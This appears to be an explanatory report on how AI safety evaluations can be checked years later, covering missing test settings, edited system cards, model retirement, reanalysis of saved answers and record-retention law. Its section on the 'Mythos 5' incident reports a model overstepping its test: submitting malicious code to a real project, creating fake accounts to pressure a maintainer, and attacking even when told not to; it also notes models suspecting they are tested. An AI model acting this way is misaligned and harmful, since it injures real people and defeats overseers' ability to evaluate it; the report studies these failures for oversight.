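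Providers that disclose more in their documents are not necessarily more open to testing. Cohere earned the highest share of its available points, 62.9%. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, the three providers without restrictions on testing, earned between 21.6% and 40.5%. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for audits, governance or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

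### What published scores leave out

A report that identified M exactly would still be hard to check if it omitted the test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such omissions are, using 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, compiled from leaderboards, evaluation programs and community contributions.

Of the collection's combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a basic rerun. For most tests, the only required settings were the temperature and the limit on answer length. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the length limit from 95.6%. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks, the collection had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

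Some of these settings may be recorded elsewhere. Much of the collection comes from converted files and copied leaderboards, so it may omit a temperature that a developer mentioned only in the text of a report. The 96.5% figure may therefore overstate what is missing for an auditor who has the full report.

The benchmarks were also thinly documented. The median benchmark had information for 10.7% of the fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or about 3 of 28. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

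To make scores easier to trace, Reuel and colleagues give each one a path with five levels: a family of related tests, a composite index (if there is one), a benchmark, a split (a part of the benchmark, such as one subject) and a metric. In their example, the path for the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" goes from the MATH family through an index by the firm Artificial Analysis to the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced-maths split and accuracy. This shows that the score covers one part of one version of the test. For M, separate paths for explosives and poisons would show differences that the 98% average could hide.

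The path identifies the test more precisely, but not the model. Reuel and colleagues' software links different spellings of a model's name, such as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and "OpenAI GPT-4". This brings scattered results together, but an auditor would still need the name as the testers wrote it, because only gpt-4-0613 specifies a dated snapshot.

### Safety reports that change after publication

Companies sometimes edit a safety report after others have begun to rely on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, its system card included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, reported that the company deleted the line within hours, for unclear reasons. A surviving copy of the original card still contains it. Kahn's article appeared on the evening of the release, so both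 versions existed that day. A citation by date alone could refer to either, but adding a hash of the file would identify which one was meant.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 begins with a dated changelog of Anthropic's edits. On February 10, the company corrected one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its original commitment in an earlier card. The correction may be fair, but adding "frontier" could exclude some models, and a reader who saved only the first version would have the broader promise. The first version has no changelog, and a later one has entries only up to February 10, so an auditor can compare the versions.

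Adding material later can also make a report's date misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5 card is dated August 7, 2025, but includes a section on the model's written reasoning that the company added on April 24, 2026. OpenAI marked the addition but called the model only "GPT-5 Thinking" in it. Readers can't tell from that name whether the card's evaluations, published more than eight months apart, were run on the same snapshot.

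Developers may also cite a safety policy as the standard that their model met. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models, included a commitment to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Anthropic later dropped this commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the main version history did not explicitly mention the removal, so anyone who read only that summary would have missed it, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. The copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, quotes a company spokesperson who called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. When Anthropic later removed a promise to stop training without adequate safeguards,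 the change was much easier to notice because the company announced a new version of the policy, as Futurism reported.

Outsiders have begun to record such edits. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. Its records could help an auditor establish which benchmarking clause applied on the day of a test. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms, including their safety frameworks, and hashes the page versions it stores. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that OpenAI removed three sentences about feedback and testing from its Safety Standards page on June 2, 2026, but judged that the company's stated commitments had not materially changed.

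Many recorded edits are trivial. In September 2026, ConductAtlas noted that several system cards had disappeared from the list on OpenAI's safety page, but OpenAI had added a "Load more" button, so the links may have moved behind it. A change that ConductAtlas recorded on the GPT-5 card's page the same day affected only links to other pages. An auditor would have to compare the two versions to know whether an alert matters. Even checks twice a day could miss a sentence that a company publishes and deletes within hours.

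### Records that providers keep internally

Document audits cannot show what providers keep in their own files. OpenAI may have an internal register that links every score in the GPT-5 card to exact weights, prompts and filters, but the scorecard would still show a zero. Abraham and Bucknall therefore treat a low score as a lack of public evidence, not as a sign of misconduct. Meta's score of 8 out of 37, the lowest of the nine, is also limited because its API was open only to selected users for part of the study, which prevented some direct checks.

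According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on information that companies share privately. A regulator with access to a company's internal register might be able to verify a link between a safety report and the model being served that customers and researchers cannot, if the company still had the register when the regulator asked for it.

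## Retired models: substitutes and saved outputs

A regulator could use an internal register to identify exactly which version of M the testers examined, but the register would not let anyone query that version after the provider had retired it. The auditor must then either test a replacement model or reanalyse whatever outputs the testers saved.

### How long hosted models last

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, recalculated Siddiqui's census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The median is about a third of the life of a four-year certificate and about a seventh of the ten years for which EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents.

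The census is a sample and includes only models with a retirement date. A model from 2025 could enter it only if its provider had already decided to withdraw it. The census therefore leaves out recent models that will last longer, and the true median is probably higher. Two of the dates were only plans. The census gives October 16, 2026 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but Google later listed October 20.

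More recent retirements have been at least as quick. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired four Claude models between June and November 2026, each 12 to 14 months after the date in its name. When one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was retired on November 30, the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 stopped working along with the dated snapshot it pointed to.

A model can be retired from one service and remain available on another. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own services on February 19, 2026, but Google Cloud set later shutdown dates for both, as Ku and Siddiqui note. They add that OpenAI removed o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept it available to developers through the API. An auditor who gets an error from the original endpoint should try other hosts, whose filters may differ.

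Published research already depends on retired models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of publication, and in 2.9% the provider had withdrawn the model before the paper appeared. About a third of the 172 papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement, when readers could no longer repeat the work through Anthropic.

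A provider's notice period limits how much anyone can save after a model's withdrawal is announced. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing computer code. Researchers protested that many published results depended on Codex, and OpenAI kept it available to them through a research access programme. Providers now promise longer notice. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports at least six months for OpenAI's generally available models and at least 60 days for Anthropic's public models, but as little as two weeks for some OpenAI preview versions.

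Many users don't replace a retired model before it shuts down. Kim searched public software projects on GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, typically by more than a month. The estimate allows for false matches, which two people identified by reading a sample of 300. It covers only changes whose descriptions mention the old model, and some of the late changes were to programs that nobody was using.

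One failure Kim describes could seriously mislead an auditor. Some programs caught the retired model's error and returned an apology or a fixed answer instead. One dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a harness turned M's errors into apologies in the same way, the judge could label all 500 as refusals, and M would score 100% even though it no longer exists.

### Stored weights and callable models

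A developer can retire a model without deleting its weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Kim summarises the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and mentions such a promise only for Anthropic, though the other two may keep their weights without having promised to.

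Storing a model's weights as files costs little compared with running the model. Keeping the model callable also requires suitable machines, working software and staff to maintain both. Anthropic says it still retires models whose weights it keeps because the cost and complexity of public access rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It says that keeping the weights lets it offer past models again, but it has not promised to do so on request.

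Anthropic has made one exception so far. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept the model available to paying users of its website and, on application, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant developers access liberally, but does not commit to doing the same for every model. An outside auditor can probably still rerun a test of Opus 3, but would need Anthropic's help to rerun a test of Claude Sonnet 3.7 once the other hosts also stop offering it.

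Even with the weights, an auditor might not be able to repeat M's test. Anthropic's promise does not mention the classifiers, routers or system prompts that may also have shaped M's refusals. The interface to a model can also change. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests to that version return an error if they include it. An auditor whose records specify a temperature of 0 would have to use an older version, which still rejects non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models.

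Outsiders also cannot check whether a company still has its old weights. *Proof of retention*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a developer register a hash of the weights when it archives them, then regularly publish a short cryptographic proof that it still holds the matching file. The proof would reveal nothing about the file's contents. As the essay points out, a developer could register and keep a file of zeros, so an outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was the real model. If nobody did, the developer could later run the archived weights on the old prompts, and the auditor could compare the new answers with the saved ones using a statistical test like that of Gao and colleagues.

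A company's willingness to bring back a model may depend on why it retired it. As reasons for retiring models, vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* lists age, maintenance costs, and legal and reputational risks, for instance from models that explain how to build pipe bombs. A regulator may be especially interested in such a model, but its provider has good reasons not to bring it back.

### Testing a replacement

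When a model is retired, most software projects that use it switch to another from the same company, usually the designated successor. Kim found that only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. An auditor might similarly run benchmark B on M's successor and treat the result as evidence about M without testing how the two models differ.

Ku and Siddiqui tested whether a replacement model gives the same answers as the one it replaces. Groq was retiring two Llama models and recommended two GPT-OSS models, which it also hosted, in their place. All four models had decided whether to approve or decline the same 50 cases, three times per case at a temperature of 0. The most frequent of the three answers counted as the model's decision.

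| First model | Second model | Relationship | Approvals, out of 50 | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Groq's recommended replacement | 23, then 6 | 19 (38%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Groq's recommended replacement | 49, then 17 | 32 (64%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Same family, different size | 49, then 23 | 26 (52%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Same family, different size | 17, then 6 | 15 (30%) |

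The first row is the most informative. Llama 3.1 8B approved nearly everything, so any stricter model would have reversed many of its decisions. Random variation between runs cannot explain the 38%. Each family has 100 model-case pairs (two models, 50 cases), and the decision varied across the three runs in only 2 of them. At that rate, chance would reverse about one decision in 50.

However, the settings may explain part of the difference. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens and had no setting for reasoning effort, while the GPT-OSS models could write up to 900 and had reasoning effort set to low. A fair comparison of the models themselves would have used equal settings where possible, but unequal settings are reasonably realistic for an auditor, because a newer model may not accept the old ones.

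The pairs were also chosen after the models had answered the cases. Siddiqui had compared models within each family and described them as predecessor and successor. Ku then found that Groq's list recommended different replacements, and re-paired the existing answers to match. Using Groq's recommendations left Ku little freedom to select a striking result. However, Groq also recommended a Qwen model as an alternative to Llama 3.3 70B, and nobody had run that model on the cases. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 38% runs from 26% to 52%. The study therefore supports a warning against assuming that a replacement is equivalent, but provides little evidence of how often replacements differ in general.

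Of the 19 reversals, 18 were from approval to refusal. If M's successor were stricter in the same way, testing the successor would make M look safer than it was. A successor with the same refusal rate as M could also be misleading. For example, M might have answered ten dangerous requests about explosives, while its successor refuses those but answers ten about poisons. Both would refuse 98% of the 500 requests, but they would disagree on 20 of them, and a test of the successor would miss all ten of M's failures.

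A later auditor may not know which replacement the provider recommended when it retired a model. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude 2, which it retired in July 2025, long before it released Opus 4.8. The company evidently updates its recommendations for old retirements, which helps developers but erases the earlier advice.

Testing the successor is still useful. If a certified product now runs on the successor, the auditor needs to know how that system behaves, regardless of how M behaved. The result belongs in a new safety claim that names the new model.

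### Reanalysing saved answers

Ku could correct the comparison without sending new requests to a model because Siddiqui had published the cases, the program and all the answers. The corrected figures therefore do not depend on whether Groq still offers the Llama models. Ku also confirmed that the files were the ones Siddiqui had deposited by comparing their hashes with those listed by the archive.

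Reanalysis is best at finding scoring errors, because an auditor can apply a second scorer to the same answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which examines tests for models that interpret images, compared two scorers on the saved answers of three models. One scorer was a language model, and the other looked for the letter of the chosen option. They agreed on every answer from two of the models and disagreed only on answers from the third, gpt-5-nano, whose answers had no recognisable letter on 10% of the questions. An average across the three models would not have shown that all the disagreement came from one of them.

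Saved answers can also reveal bad test items, although this usually takes the answers of many models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 test items. One analysis calculates the discrimination of each item i:

r_i = correlation, across models, between the score on item i and the total score on all other items.

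A good item has a high r_i, because models that do well on the rest of the test tend to get it right. If r_i is near zero, strong models do no better on the item than weak ones, and if it is negative, they do worse. In either case, the item may be ambiguous or its official answer may be wrong. In saved results from 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, one question had an r_i of 0.84, and some others were near zero or negative. A low value does not prove that an item is faulty, but it is a reason for someone to read it.

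Another analysis grouped the items of a reasoning test by which models got them right. The test, bAbI Task 15, gives a few facts and asks questions such as which animal Emily is afraid of. The groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. A model's score therefore depended partly on how readily it named particular animals, for instance because people commonly fear wolves, as well as on deduction. The same method could show whether refusals on B depend on an alarming word in the request rather than on how dangerous the request is. An auditor would need other models' answers to B as well as M's, so testers have a reason to pool their records.

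Results for subgroups need less data. Suppose that 25 of B's 500 requests were in Swahili and that all ten of M's failures were among them. Anyone with the requests and the scores could calculate years later that M refused 15 of the 25 Swahili requests, or 60%. But 25 is a small sample, so a careful auditor would want to send M another hundred requests in Swahili to see whether the weakness was real.

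Saved files don't contain the retired model's answers to those hundred new requests, but statistical methods can provide an estimate. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts models' benchmark results from stored answers. Part of its data comes from the Every Eval Ever collection and covers 45 models that had all answered every question on five benchmarks. Such predictions may help fill in an average score, but they are less suited to a safety investigation, which often concerns a model that behaved unlike the others.

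Critics of publishing item-level data object that developers may train on the released questions, which would spoil the test. The proposal behind OpenEval allows for delayed release, restricted access or holding back a set of questions. Another objection is the extra work, but according to the proposal, testers only have to convert, check and upload answers they already have. Maintaining a shared collection costs more and needs continuous funding.

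### Errors in the reanalysis

A reanalysis can also contain errors, which may be hard to see in the final figures. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) re-examined its own audit of five safety benchmarks on two downloadable models and found five kinds of fault in the programs that produced the results. Such faults can silently change or reverse an audit's conclusion.

An auditor may use a program to reword dangerous requests and test whether a model refuses them only because of their wording. If the program fails and leaves the text unchanged, the refusal rate stays the same, and the model appears robust to rewording. Other faults include a search pattern that extracts the wrong part of an answer, a scoring method that departs from the benchmark's own, and a measure that doesn't suit the type of benchmark. If the auditor compares the original and reworded versions of each request, the program must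 also keep each pair together when resampling the data, or the margin of error will be wrong.

After these checks, *Auditing the Audit* counted none of its ten benchmark-model pairs as confirming a finding. Repairing one fault in the programs had introduced another. The paper therefore recommends that auditors whose results may inform regulation publish a history of the errors they found and corrected, since readers can't tell from the final number alone whether an analysis is sound.

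*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* covered much the same faults a few months later and also reported one in its own program, which had been copying the official answers into the models' answers, so that the models seemed to agree with the answer key. The error reduced the number of unanimous conflicts, which can point to a wrong official answer, from 134 to 12. Anyone who reanalyses M's answers should therefore work on a copy and preserve the analysis program along with the result.

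Saved records can show that a fault occurred without showing how much it affected the scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault, using logged settings, rescored outputs and manual inspection. It recorded whether each benchmark had each fault, but estimated the effect on the scores only where a meaningful comparison was possible. If a length limit cut off M's answers, for example, the log can show that this happened, but nobody can recover the missing text.

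### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

A 2026 investigation shows how much more investigators can learn from saved records while the original model is still available. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concerns a July 2026 cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

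In the saved transcript, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas", but the transcript could not show whether the model would have stopped if it had known that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario. Because long tests exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, the harness regularly replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The investigators generated such a summary for the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access used the original transcripts to produce the responses of websites and tools.

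With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the investigators also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A mistaken belief about the maintainer was therefore not enough to explain the attack, and the transcript alone could not have supported that conclusion.

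The investigators also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, and the results give another reason for caution about substitutes. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in only 0.3%. An investigator with access only to the successor would rarely have seen this behaviour. The newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

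The replay has other limits. The investigators left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. They relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the models' actions, and they lacked the information about training needed to explain the behaviour with confidence.

The replay required complete transcripts, including the tools' responses, because the simulator had to imitate them. It also required the process that generated the summaries and the models' full written reasoning. Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that a small number of researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked with redacted ones. UK AISI and GitHub, which hosted the attacked project, removed what the model had left there. This was right for the people affected, but it makes the transcripts more important because later investigators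 will not find those traces at their original addresses.

The investigators also needed Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers cannot buy. Anthropic plans to keep the standard model in service until at least June 9, 2027. After its retirement, anyone who wanted to try a seventeenth addition to the summary would need Anthropic to load the stored weights and run them without the classifiers.

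## What laws and audit rules require to be kept

So far, a later auditor's access to M's saved answers, or to M itself, has depended mainly on what the developer and the testers chose to keep. Some laws now limit that choice by setting a retention period, which is how long someone must keep a record. Most of these laws cover descriptions of tests rather than the test items and answers.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act sets retention periods for high-risk systems, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets them for general-purpose models such as M. In the United States, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has one short retention duty.

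| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long | Who may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical, quality-management and certification documents | 10 years from the system's release | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs of the system in operation | At least 6 months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
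| Code, transparency chapter | Signatory with a general-purpose model | Model documentation | At least 10 years from the model's release | AI Office, and companies that build on the model |
| Code, Measure 10.1 | Signatory whose model poses "systemic risk" | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years from the model's release | AI Office |
| Code, Measure 9.4 | Signatory whose model poses "systemic risk" | Records of serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | AI Office and national authorities, which receive incident reports |
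| SB 53 | Developer that redacts a published safety document | The unredacted information | 5 years | California's Attorney General, who enforces the law |

### High-risk systems in the EU

If a company builds M into a product that screens job applicants, it becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system under the AI Act. *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep its technical documentation, its quality-management documents, its declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements, and any approvals and decisions from the outside bodies that certify such products.

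The technical documentation is the most useful part for an auditor. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, which include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, "test logs", and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that keeps only an average score therefore doesn't comply. But the annex does not define a test log, so one provider might keep the model's answer to every question, and another only a list of runs with dates and totals. The annex also does not require the test data itself.

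Article 19 covers a different kind of log, which records events while the system is in use so that the provider and others can notice risks or substantial modifications (Springlex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*, 2024). The provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the company may have lawfully deleted the log of that applicant's case while keeping its pre-release test reports. An investigator could then see what the company claimed about the product but would be unable to check how it handled the application.

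Article 18 also covers providers that go bankrupt or close within the ten years. Each member state decides how their documents will remain available, so the arrangements may differ between countries.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 18 and 19, but it let somewhat larger companies submit simplified technical documentation, an option previously limited to small companies.

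A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design never changes. A company that releases its hiring product in November 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to keep the ten-year file, while a competitor that releases a similar product a month later will have to.

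### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The developer of M has separate duties because M is a general-purpose model. The AI Act requires the developer to prepare technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The retention periods come from the Code. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the Code's transparency chapter covers the documentation that all general-purpose models need, and Measure 10.1 of its safety chapter covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

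The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that developers may decline to sign the Code and show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties behind the Code since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

Measure 10.1, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a signatory to keep "a detailed description" of its evaluations, with their results and strategies. An auditor could learn from this description how M's testers arrived at 98%, but could not use it to count the refusals again. The Act also leaves the choice of tests largely to developers. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that it requires evaluations of systemic-risk models without specifying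 which ones would provide meaningful evidence. The file on M may therefore describe tests that no other developer has run.

Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about risk and their reasons for choosing certain methods. Measure 10.1 sets no retention period for these records, and it lets signatories compile them when the AI Office asks. An explanation that a company compiles in 2033 for a decision made in 2027 will be weaker evidence than a note written at the time. The summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu goes further than the text by applying a ten-year period to detailed records of safety and risk management in general.

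The ten-year period may also be too short for later versions of a model. It starts when the developer places "the model" on the market, and under the Code one model may have many versions. Suppose the developer releases model M in January 2027 and tests a new version under the same name in January 2033. If the period runs from the first release, the developer could discard the new results in January 2037, after four years. The AI Office could argue that each version has its own starting date, because the Code's definition of "model" refers to whichever versions are relevant in context. Measure 9.4 avoids this dispute for incident records by using the later of two dates.

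The Code has stronger rules on copies held outside the company. Signatories must give the AI Office their Model Report, the main safety report on a model, by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. They may redact it only where national security law requires it. They must send each update within five business days of confirming it, with a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months. A regulator with these copies could detect an unannounced edit like the one OpenAI made to its GPT-4.5 system card.

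The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, but gives developers several ways to show this. According to the glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer may securely give the AI Office adequate amounts of its evaluation data and code, along with documentation of its methods and computing environment. That would come close to a full evaluation record. But the developer may instead show that independent parties have successfully reproduced its evaluations, or that it used publicly available interfaces and tools. The last two kinds of evidence may be of little use after the model is retired, even if they are convincing in the year of the test.

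### Orders to keep evidence

The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office, in the cases it supervises, order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. For M, such an order could cover far more of the record, including the 500 answers, the judge's verdicts and the classifier settings. Model weights are arguably data too, so the Office might be able to order M's developer to keep them.

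The power applies to AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot built on M by M's developer, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems from banks and law enforcement. The power does not cover the hiring product in the example because its provider did not develop M, so national authorities would supervise it.

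A company that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. During an inspection, officials may also copy records themselves, which is safer than relying on the company to keep them.

An order can't bring back deleted files, however. Under EU law, the AI Office has five years to impose penalties, counted from the infringement or, if it is ongoing, from the day it ends. A provider may delete operational logs after six months, a tenth of that time. To be useful, an order would often have to be issued before anyone knows which records will matter to the case.

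### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places further duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

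This leaves part of the evaluation record unprotected. M's developer must keep a table of dangerous requests if it includes the table in a report and blacks it out before publication. But if the report gives only the 98%, the developer has redacted nothing, and the retention duty does not cover the requests or the answers. A developer that writes a more detailed report can therefore have to keep more.

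The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. For a model deployed for 16.4 months, that is about six years and four months. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Those amendments appear to have removed the requirement to keep such detailed test records. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers do not have to keep any records under it yet.

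The original wording had two advantages over the EU rules. It tied the retention period to the model's actual use, and it required the record to contain enough information for an outsider to repeat the test.

### Ten years of documents, sixteen months of access

Ku and Siddiqui point out that how long a model stays on the market is unrelated to how long its documents must be kept. They conclude that Articles 18 and 19 of the AI Act do not set a single 120-month retention period for all records, and that neither article requires the exact model version, its weights or its endpoint to remain available.

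The median lifespan in Siddiqui's census of retired models was 16.4 months. If the ten-year period starts on the day of the model's release, the share of it during which an auditor can query the model is

16.4 / 120 ≈ 0.137, or about 14%.

For the other 103.6 months, more than eight and a half years, the provider must keep documents about a model that outsiders can no longer query. The shortest-lived model in the census, at 3.9 months, would be available for about 3% of the ten-year period, and the longest-lived, at 40.3 months, for about 34%. The census probably understates typical lifespans, but a model would have to last five years to be available for half of the period.

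The overlap can be even smaller for a high-risk system because, under Article 18, the ten years start when the product is released rather than when the model inside it is. If the company releases its hiring product when M is a year old, and M is available for 16.4 months in total, the two periods will overlap for 4.4 months, or less than 4% of the ten years.

The retention duties in the Code and SB 53, like those in the two articles of the AI Act, apply to information and do not require anyone to keep a model callable. A developer could therefore comply with every rule in the table and still leave an auditor unable to rerun any tests.

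Retiring old models is defensible, because keeping every one available would be expensive and some are dangerous or have known security faults. But retirement strengthens the case for keeping a model's raw outputs, where the rules are weakest, because those outputs may then be the only direct evidence of how the model behaved.

### Audits by outside firms

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that standards for how AI developers should work with outside auditors are still at an early stage. Most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives outsiders confidential information, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms are rarely public. The developer can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of such an assessment.

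An audit contract could specify how long to keep the audit's records, but a later auditor might have no way of knowing whether it did.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify developers' safety claims under standardised terms, with deep access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two upper levels are not yet feasible.

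Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A certificate for M might depend on a particular snapshot and safety classifier. If the provider replaced the classifier in the third month, the finding would lapse then instead of misleading customers for another four years. To detect such changes, they recommend continuous automated monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

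This would work only if the auditor had recorded the original configuration precisely enough to recognise a change. It also makes old records more important, because a customer who bought access to M in the second month relied on a finding that was valid at the time, and may need the evidence for it in court years later. Nobody should therefore be allowed to delete the evidence behind a finding because the finding has lapsed.

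The plan's eight design principles and eight recommendations do not include a retention period, but one recommendation is to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The PCAOB's standards have detailed rules on what auditors must keep.

### Financial audits and drug safety studies

The US rules for financial auditors date largely from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was found to have destroyed documents. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted its good laboratory practice rules in 1978, after inspectors found serious faults, and sometimes fraud, in animal studies of drug safety. In both fields, the authorities had learned that they could not trust a conclusion without reliable records behind it.

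| | Audits of US public companies | Laboratory studies of drug safety |
|---|---|---|
| Retention period | 7 years from the release of the audit report | The shortest that applies: 2 years after approval of the drug, 5 years after submission of the results, or 2 years after the end of a study never submitted |
| Material | Workpapers, including evidence against the auditor's conclusion | Raw data, protocol, final report, specimens and samples of the tested substance |
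| Later changes | No deletions once the file is complete, at most 14 days after the report; additions need a date, a name and a reason | The original entry must stay legible; changes need a date, a signature and a reason |
| Who is responsible | The office of the audit firm that issued the report | A named person in charge of the archive |
| Main penalties | Up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Disqualification of the laboratory, after which the FDA can disregard its studies |

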